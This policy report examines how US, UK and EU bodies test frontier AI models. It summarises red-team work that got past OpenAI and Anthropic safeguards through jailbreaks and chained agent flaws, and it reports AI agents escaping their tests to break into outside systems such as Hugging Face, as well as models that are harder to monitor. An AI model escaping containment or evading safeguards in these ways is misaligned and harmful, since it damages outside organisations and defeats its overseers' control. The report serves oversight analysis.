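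CAISI found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on websites for its user. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they had logged in to. At first, CAISI thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. After more work, its team, which included specialists in both software security and AI, got past those protections by combining the flaws with a weakness specific to AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time. A team with less time, or with only one kind of specialist, might have reported the flaws as harmless.

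AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports about its biological safeguards. Some described jailbreaks that worked on many different harmful requests, and others described gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful content through without any filter checking it. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI sometimes built a special version of the system so AISI could examine a problem further. OpenAI responded to the reports by changing the software, correcting how it enforced its policies, and retraining some of its filters.

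OpenAI reported AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, AISI could still find jailbreaks that beat every layer, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

The government testers working with Anthropic found ways to mislead its filters and to disguise harmful content from them. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses one at a time. It redesigned the structure of its safeguards in response to one jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped only that attack, not similar ones. The teams were in contact every day during critical periods. When Anthropic published its account, it was still working on its response to another recent jailbreak.

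### Who reported the results

Nearly everything the public knows about these tests comes from the two companies. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* runs to a few paragraphs and refers readers to the companies' posts. So does NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a statement from the standards agency that houses CAISI.

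What the posts do report is believable. Both companies made the unflattering admission that government testers had repeatedly beaten their defences, and AISI and CAISI would probably not have recommended accounts they knew to be false, though they had less reason to object to omissions. The posts do not give the number of attacks that failed, the severity of each weakness or the number left unrepaired. Without those figures, "more than a dozen" reports could mean that the safeguards were poor or that the testers were very thorough.

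The public is also more likely to hear about a collaboration that went well, because neither side would have much reason to write a post about a serious report that the company ignored. Some failures do become public. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 unauthorised actions by models in AISI's own hacking tests. But those actions affected outsiders, whom AISI and the software site GitHub had to notify, whereas a company that leaves a weakness in its filters unfixed has nobody to notify.

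### Does cooperation weaken the evaluator?

AISI says it aims both to help governments understand AI's risks and to help leading developers make their systems more secure. These aims can conflict. A tester who has spent months helping to repair a safeguard has a stake in its success, and may be a poor judge of whether it is now good enough. The tester also needs the company's consent to test again, which is a reason to word criticism gently. Some of the pressure could be political. Schwartz, in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government*, worries that OpenAI's lobbying for favourable rules could undermine the purpose of an independent safety body.

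CAISI has a more obvious conflict of interest. NIST describes its task as collaborating with American developers to protect the private sector and "American AI innovations". CAISI also compares those developers' models with Chinese ones. It can do both jobs honestly, but it gives the American companies months of help with their security and then publishes comparisons in which security counts in their favour.

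The companies argue, however, that testers found more because the two sides worked so closely together. AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, knew how the safeguards fitted together and did not risk being banned, because OpenAI had switched off bans for the tests. OpenAI wrote that these conditions exposed failures that malicious users would have found much harder to discover. The testers working with Anthropic could first develop an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it to one defence after another. Both companies also thought that long collaborations revealed problems that a single round of tests would miss.

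This argument is convincing for the safeguards against biological misuse, because an outsider often sees only a refusal. It is less convincing for ChatGPT Agent, because CAISI attacked the released product. Early access helped CAISI understand the design, but a skilled outsider might have found the same flaws eventually. A weakness that only an insider could find is also less urgent to fix, though attackers have years to look for it and can share what they learn.

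Outside testing can also find serious failures. In spring 2026 GAO's investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and got each of them to produce a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours. The products refused, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around these measures every time with common techniques. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The plans involved explosives and attacks on the electrical grid, so the result does not contradict AISI's view that OpenAI's biological safeguards had improved. But a year of close work on one danger evidently had not made these products safe against others.

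A government can use both kinds of tester. One team can help the developer fix problems, while another tests the product as a customer would, without the developer's knowledge. The United States already has something like this, since GAO works for Congress and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. The covert team doesn't need anyone's permission, but it can test only products already on sale.

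## The United States: from compulsory reports to a classified voluntary test

For about a year, American developers of the largest AI models were legally required to report to the government. President Biden imposed this requirement in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Since then the government has relied on testing agreements that companies can leave, and in June 2026 it added a classified test of models' hacking ability.

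### What the 2023 order made developers report

The duty covered any company that was training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Companies also had to report computing clusters with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Even at full speed, a cluster of that size would take 10⁶ seconds, or nearly 12 days, to reach the training threshold.

Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from theft and tampering. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, developers had to report whatever their own tests had already found about biological weapons, software attacks, manipulation of events and self-replication.

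The government could have used these reports to learn about a company's security and plans, which it cannot learn by prompting a model. But a company that had run no tests had no results to report. The order did not give officials access to the models or the power to stop a release.

A threshold of computing power is easy to apply because developers know before training whether they will cross it. But it measures danger only roughly, since it misses models that gain dangerous skills with less computing power. Few if any of the models on sale while the reporting duty was in force had clearly crossed 10²⁶, so many of the reports may have concerned future plans.

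In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun to compel AI developers to submit reports, including safety test results. The department ran a pilot survey and in September proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never completed the rule. It did not publish the developers' answers, so outsiders cannot judge whether they were accurate or whether officials learned anything from them. Trump had campaigned against the executive order that required the reports as one that "hinders AI Innovation", and the order and its reporting requirement ended on 20 January 2025.

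### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, has never had the power to demand a model from a developer. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer.

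The American and British institutes nevertheless published the results of their first joint pre-release tests, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. Using publicly known jailbreaks, the American testers got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. On the 40 hacking tasks in Cybench, o1 solved 45% and the best earlier model 35%, a difference of four tasks.

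On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their own agreements to fit Trump's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the developers never released.

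The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* stresses that any of the companies can withdraw from these arrangements at any time, and that CAISI can neither order a company to produce documents nor delay a release. The article suggests that companies participate partly to prevent legislation, a weaker motive under an administration that prefers light regulation.

CAISI is also exposed to political pressure. Collin Burns, a researcher at Anthropic, left the company to become CAISI's director. The White House pushed him out after four days, reportedly because of his connection to Anthropic. A testing body needs people who have built frontier models, and most such people have worked for a company it tests.

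Meta was not part of the May agreements. In June officials pressed it to join, and a Meta spokesman replied that "we hope to sign the agreement soon", according to Quartz (2026). Neither Meta nor CAISI seems to have announced a signed agreement since.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its main purpose is to protect American computer networks, and its third section deals with frontier models. The Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), differs in several places from common descriptions of the order.

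The section first directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Grammatically, that phrase refers to setting the threshold, but most commentators take it to mean the director also decides which models are above it.

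The same agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get early access. The government's access lasts at most 30 days and comes before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners".

News reports often shorten this to 30 days before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) describes government previews before models "are released to the public". But a model can reach trusted partners weeks before the public. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June and was still waiting for approval of a broad launch on 7 July. If the framework had applied, the government's preview period would have ended by 26 June.

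The 30 days are also a maximum, so a three-day review would comply with the order. A full 30-day review would include 20 to 22 working days, just enough to meet the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as a minimum.

Finally, the section is not to be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot use the order as the legal basis for licensing, but a later section expressly preserves their powers under other laws.

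| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Models affected | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability |
| What the government receives | Reports on training, security and safety tests | Access to the model |
| Timing | Continuing, from the planning of a training run | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
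| Power to block a release | None | None |

### What the 2026 order leaves out

The order does not require participating developers to hand over their own test results, describe their training data or explain how they protect the weights. The Congressional Research Service thinks participants might face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of red-team tests, but the order does not oblige them to answer. (The reporting mandate of October 2026 is a separate measure about incidents.) The 2023 order let the government demand information but gave it no right to the model, which it can now ask for. Testers need both the model and the information, because a developer's results and methods show them where to look and what others have already tried.

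The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that deceived its users, would not be covered unless it was also good enough at hacking. CAISI can examine these other risks under its own agreements, but the order does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role in the new process.

Measuring a model's ability is a better guide to danger than counting operations, but nobody can tell whether a model is covered until someone has tested it. The government therefore depends on developers to come forward with models that might be covered. A company could also keep a powerful model for its own use and never plan a release, which would leave no date from which to count back the 30 days.

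### How voluntary is the arrangement?

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Protect Democracy, which campaigns against authoritarian government, describes what followed in its *Complaint* (2026). Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and public access to both models stopped worldwide. The government first let a limited set of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, without naming them or explaining how it had chosen them, then lifted the controls on 30 June. No one had previously used this legal authority to control access to an AI model.

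OpenAI released GPT-5.6 two weeks after the directive. The company said it was starting with trusted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. It argues that OpenAI acted in response to what it had seen happen to Anthropic. It also says the export controls starkly contradict the order's ban on licensing, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

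The fear of retaliation is reasonable, but the legal contradiction is less clear, because the Commerce Department did not rely on the order. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully impose licensing without a statute, and that courts would soon stop an attempt. That argument makes a general licensing rule less worrying, but it would have been little help to a company with ninety minutes to respond.

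Two episodes in one month make refusal riskier than the word "voluntary" implies, though they do not amount to a licensing system, in which the law would require permission for every release. This pressure may bring the government more models to test, but it also gives companies less reason to volunteer damaging information, because they cannot know how officials will use it.

### The framework that nobody published

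The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies at the White House on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies present, including Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. Meta therefore seems to accept the framework, whether or not it has signed with CAISI.

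Most public information about the framework's contents comes from people briefed at those meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either of the last two. During the review, developers' models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would take part.

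Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes it more likely that the tested model is the one people will use. British inspectors could not confirm that match for most of Huawei's products. But a company with a launch date has little time to fix what the testers find. Testers would also miss problems like those seen with Mythos Preview, which showed up mainly in earlier versions.

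The order made no exception for open-weight models, but the framework excludes them. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it depends on the cooperation of companies that have no reason to cooperate. That is a fair point about Chinese developers, but it doesn't justify letting an American company skip the review by publishing its weights, which it could not recall if testers later found a danger.

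The timetable is also unclear. Tech Policy Press points out that outsiders don't know when the 30 days begin, what would justify an extension, or what happens when the period ends. It proposes a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model. This would protect companies from indefinite delay, but an agency that found something alarming just before the deadline would need another legal power to act on it.

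### The lawsuit and the refusal

On 3 August a White House official declined to describe the framework, saying that the administration was not going to "broadcast" things merely because they were unclassified. Four days later Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued four agencies. It wanted the procedure, the terms, the names of participants, the criteria for trusted partners and the legal authority, and said it was not seeking the classified benchmark or threshold.

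More than 25 organisations from left and right also wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the largest companies, which have seen the rules, over smaller and open-source developers, most of which have not (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026) and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By then, the White House had asked companies to let it test new models before Britain did.

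On 30 October the government responded to Protect Democracy by withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

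The government cited three exemptions to withhold the seven pages, covering classified national security information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged communications within government. The first is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless the government classified the document later or regards only parts of it as classified. The third is an awkward fit for a document that officials had discussed with a room full of companies. A court may still accept these exemptions, but for now developers who were not in the room cannot read the rules they might be asked to follow.

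### CAISI's reports

In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on 26 June. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" and work alongside the NSA. Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about insecure Chinese models.

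Any pause was short or partial, because CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July and then joint results with AISI on Kimi K3, also a Chinese model. CAISI has agreements with five American developers, but it does not seem to have published a comparable report devoted to a new American model since June. American businesses can therefore read more of their government's findings about Chinese models than about the American models they are more likely to buy.

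### Should the test be secret?

Governments have good reasons to keep test questions secret. A developer that has the questions can train a model to answer them, either deliberately or by accidentally including them in its training data. The model's score is then a poor measure of its ability on new tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, looked much closer to American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's selection, which included private tests. A developer could also train its model to fail the questions to avoid review.

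Publishing a benchmark of hacking ability can also be dangerous, because criminals could use any working attacks or unrepaired flaws it contains. Even a list of the subjects it covers might show foreign intelligence services which weaknesses the NSA worries about most. The Congressional Research Service adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems creates a new target for attackers, so it also makes sense to limit who sees the results.

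Because the test is classified, outsiders cannot find mistakes in it. Suppose the benchmark had 40 tasks and a model became covered if it solved at least half. A model with a true success rate of 55% on such tasks would, by chance, solve fewer than half about one time in five. More tasks or repeated runs would reduce this error, but outsiders cannot find out whether the NSA uses them. Poor elicitation could distort the results more than chance does, because it would make every model look weaker than it is.

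Public evaluations have contained errors of this sort, and readers could allow for them because the testers disclosed their methods. CAISI reported that GPT-5 had looked up some Cybench answers online, and AISI reported a configuration error in its Zero Energy network. The NSA's skilled staff may catch such errors themselves. But the British board that supervised the inspection of Huawei also had skilled staff and secret clearances, and it assured ministers that all was well while the inspectors were working from incomplete code.

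The order leaves some room for outside review, because it allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". More importantly, the case for secrecy applies to the test questions and perhaps to the threshold, but hardly to the rules on who may see a model, how long a review lasts and how a company becomes a trusted partner. The government could publish those rules without revealing the questions.

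### A proposal for independent assessors

In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed a way to check the classified test without making it public. Its author, Mingyan (Iris) Liu, reads the order as letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outsider to catch errors. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres. These are non-profit institutions, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that do long-term technical work for the government.

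Liu's proposal is based on FedRAMP, the programme through which federal agencies approve cloud services. An outside assessor examines the service, and government officials then decide whether to authorise it. Under the proposal, officials with security clearance would still make the final decision about an AI model.

The research centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience working with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. That would make them more independent than CAISI, which needs developers' consent to keep testing.

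They would be less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds much of their work, so an assessor that embarrassed the NSA would be criticising part of its main customer. Its reports would presumably stay classified too. The proposal could catch technical mistakes, such as too few tasks or weak elicitation, but it would give the public little new evidence that the process was fair.

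Liu concedes that another assessor would add time and cost but thinks both are manageable, given the centres' existing contracts. Time seems the harder problem because a review can last at most 30 days. The assessors could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark between releases, on models whose abilities are already well known, and reviewing only doubtful cases while a developer waits.

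Liu's other recommendation is easier to carry out. NIST would consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function an organisation performs. A hospital network or a software maintainer could then see whether it qualified for early access and challenge a refusal. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could secretly favour political allies or companies he had invested in. Published criteria would make such favouritism harder to hide if the government also published the list of partners.

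## The European Union: legal powers to demand documents and access

The European Commission can demand access to a developer's model, which American officials can only request. The EU's 2024 AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the Commission could only discuss those duties with developers. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office.

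Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of the model's training data, and most must also document the model in detail. The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's help site for the Act, they must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. The EU should therefore learn about a large model before its release.

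### From documents to testing

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand the documents developers must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. This could include records of who can copy the weights. A developer that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine.

Article 92 lets the Commission test a model itself for either of two purposes, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The first is to check whether a developer complies, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The Commission can therefore test a model it suspects of posing a systemic risk without requesting documents first. It can appoint outside experts to do the testing,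 according to its *Article 92* page.

Access can be through an API, the connection that lets other programs send requests to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code is an odd example, because a model's abilities are in its weights. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft procedural rules also covered the weights and the computers that host the model. The European Commission later adopted Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, whose opening recital repeats the Act's broader wording. That wording seems wide enough to include white-box access, though a developer could argue that a particular test doesn't need it.

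Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order a developer to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. An AI Office that could not test models well would therefore struggle to use this power.

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

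The Act does not require developers to wait for approval before releasing a model. It gives the Commission strong powers over models already on the market, but much weaker powers over whether and when a model is released.

### What developers write down, and who receives it

The Act describes these duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Signing is voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. According to the Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed.

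The Code's transparency chapter applies to all general-purpose models. It includes a Model Documentation Form, which lets companies record what the Act requires, according to the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The form covers the model's design, training process and data sources, and the computing power and energy used to develop it. The company keeps the form up to date and gives the information to the AI Office on request. Companies that build products on the model receive part of the information.

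The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Each developer writes a framework that explains how it will assess risks, which risks it would consider unacceptable and who in the company is responsible. It then writes a report on each model. The developer must send this report to the AI Office before the model goes on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, another law firm's guide.

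The model report describes the model and how the developer expects it to behave. It explains how the developer identified and tested for risks, which safeguards it added, and why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators, or explains why the developer didn't use any. To help the AI Office interpret the results, the developer attaches at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test. Five examples can show what a test looked like, but they are too few to check the scores. If the developer had marked one answer in ten wrongly, a random set of five would contain no mistakes 59% of the time.

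| Document | Models | When the AI Office receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | All general-purpose models | On request |
| Safety and security framework | Those with systemic risk | Unprompted, within five business days of the company confirming it |
| Model report | Those with systemic risk | Unprompted, by the time the model goes on the market |
| Further detail on the model's design, tests and safeguards | Those with systemic risk | On request |

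A company acting in good faith can send the full model report up to 15 business days late, but it must promptly send an interim version explaining why it decided to go ahead. The AI Office might therefore not see the detailed test results until three weeks after the public started using the model.

Developers must normally also let independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if they looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code calls for "appropriate" access without setting a level, because the access needed varies with the risk and the test. Its clearest number is the minimum of 20 business days. The AI Office does not have to adopt the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed. For now, the developer decides what is appropriate, and the AI Office can object once it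 learns what the developer did.

### The first requests

The AI Office first used its new powers three weeks after it got them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August 2026. That date fits what Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that week.

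Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that requests went to more than 30 developers, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* specifies that this figure refers to questions about copyright. Those went to developers that had not published the summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Only some developers of the "most advanced" models had to answer questions about security. Virkkunen did not name them and said the Commission had left out companies with which it was already in close contact.

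In its security questions, the Commission asked how developers protect their models and buildings so that neither people nor AI systems can steal a model. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. These are sensible first questions because the Commission cannot answer them by testing models, and a small office can send the same questions to several companies at once.

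Each request was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition cases, a simple request is the milder of two forms, and a binding decision can follow. Euractiv describes a similar process here, in which the Commission can send a second request if a company does not answer, and then fine the company for ignoring it.

In October the Commission put separate questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests that summer (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 9 October 2026). The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report (*EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

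According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was asking by November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which AISI had been investigating in its own tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the Commission. In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing their answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg had just reported that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission does not seem to have published any of the answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies told it anything new.

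### Does the Act reach a developer's own tests?

The October questions concern events before the models went on sale, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore treated the case as a test of how far the law extends.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to argue that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agent broke into, has customers in the EU.

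Scannell has a stronger argument than the Commission about the escape itself. The exemption does not cover tests "in real world conditions", but the escape was not such a test. The Act defines these tests as trials of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to attack Hugging Face.

His "very clearly" is too strong, because some of the Act's duties start before release. A developer must notify the Commission of a large model while still developing it, and can hardly write the model report without testing the model. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. This seems a stronger basis for the Commission's case. If a company later sells the model in the EU, the Commission can ask whether the company's risk assessment took the escape into account, without having to prove that the escape itself broke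 the law.

This argument works only for models that a company eventually releases in the EU. If the courts read the exemption as Scannell does, the EU would have little power over a dangerous model that a company kept for its own use. The American order of June 2026 has the same gap.

### How ENISA got Mythos 5

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 through negotiation. The talks between the EU and the company had started with an earlier Mythos model. In May 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had offered access to its newest model without being asked. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times but had not yet discussed access, according to a news item carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC (2026).

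Another item on MEXC quotes an unnamed person as saying that Anthropic had told EU officials to seek permission from the United States. The person said the White House was worried about sharing Mythos with foreign governments in general, not with the EU in particular. This is thin evidence, but it is consistent with the later American request that companies hold models back from AISI.

On 10 September Regnier announced that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was "now testing it", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The agency already had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Regnier gave no details of the tests, but they presumably covered hacking, since ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA does not seem to have published any results.

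Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected partners three months before the EU got access. American export controls restricted the model from 12 to 30 June, so they explain less than three weeks of the delay. AISI was able to test Mythos 5 even while the controls were in force. When the EU's access was announced, Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1, and ENISA was testing the previous version.

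From 2 August, the Commission could have threatened to use Article 92, and ENISA got access less than six weeks later. The new powers may have helped, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic". The Commission might also have had trouble relying on the Act, which applies to models that a company places on the EU market. A model that Anthropic offers only to chosen partners might not count, depending on who the partners are. The Commission declined to comment on which model versions were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

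### Hungary's proposal to put EU teams inside the companies

In October Hungary circulated an informal discussion paper that would give the EU much earlier access. It proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts who would join the work while companies were still developing and testing their models. According to *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026), the team could assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the development of a model it judged dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's science and technology minister, promoted the idea again on 1 December, when EU telecoms ministers met in Brussels. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested something similar, but argued that companies' voluntary promises were not enough.

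A permanent team would solve several problems with brief tests. It could see earlier versions of a model, where the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview appeared, and would not have to fit its work into the last few days before a launch. Like the inspectors in Banbury, it could stay for years, but its experts would come from the EU rather than the company.

But the EU would probably need a new law to stop a model during development, since the AI Act exempts that stage. It would also need the cooperation of the United States, where most of the companies are. The White House objected to Britain testing finished models before it did, so it would be unlikely to welcome European officials with the power to halt American models. The part of the plan that seems achievable is a team that observes and reports by agreement with the company. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the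 Choices* that Amodei had already committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators.

### Did the law make up for limited staff and late access?

The Commission argues that it gets most of what it needs without using its legal powers, which it turns to when talking is not enough. Since August 2025 the AI Office has received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, and it intends to keep these as its "first tool of choice". Mätzler, who saw this from the companies' side, calls the approach before August very cooperative. The Commission can also point to the threat of enforcement behind the talks. On 11 September Regnier told journalists that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models.

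Critics reply that the AI Office mostly learns what companies choose to write down. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three policy organisations argue that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. They call for the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example by checking how much computing power a company used or what its tests actually found.

Martino Lena adds that the Code lets companies decide what counts as an adequate justification. Her example is the report on GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI counted the model's refusals as successes when it measured dangerous abilities. This judgement is cautious, because it assumes the model could have done the task, but the Code did not require OpenAI to present it as a judgement. She proposes a public list of such decisions that all developers would have to explain.

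The lack of staff makes it harder to check these claims. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank that also signed the open letter. The report found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That would be about five people for each of the 30 or so companies that received requests in August. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing and can hire outside experts. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may be the cheapest way to discover that a company's answers are false.

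So far, the EU's legal powers have made up for its weaknesses in getting answers from companies, but not in testing models. The AI Office required dozens of companies to respond to its questions, including some that had ignored its voluntary requests. Neither AISI nor CAISI could have required this. But the EU's only known testing of Mythos 5 started months after Britain's, which depended on Anthropic's voluntary cooperation.

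Access required by law might still prove more durable than voluntary access. When AISI lost its early access in September, it had no legal claim to get it back. A developer that refused the Commission access under Article 92 would risk a fine and possibly the loss of its European sales. That gives companies a reason to resist pressure from Washington, at least for models they want to sell in Europe. Nobody will know how strong that reason is until the Commission demands access that a developer does not want to give.

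## AI agent break-ins in 2026 and the duty to report incidents

In October 2026, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which AI agents reached the internet during the companies' internal training and testing and got into other organisations' computer systems. Testing each model shortly before its launch would have done little to prevent this, because several of the agents ran on early versions or on prototypes that the companies never planned to release. Governments mostly could not learn about the incidents until someone told them.

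### The Medicare portal

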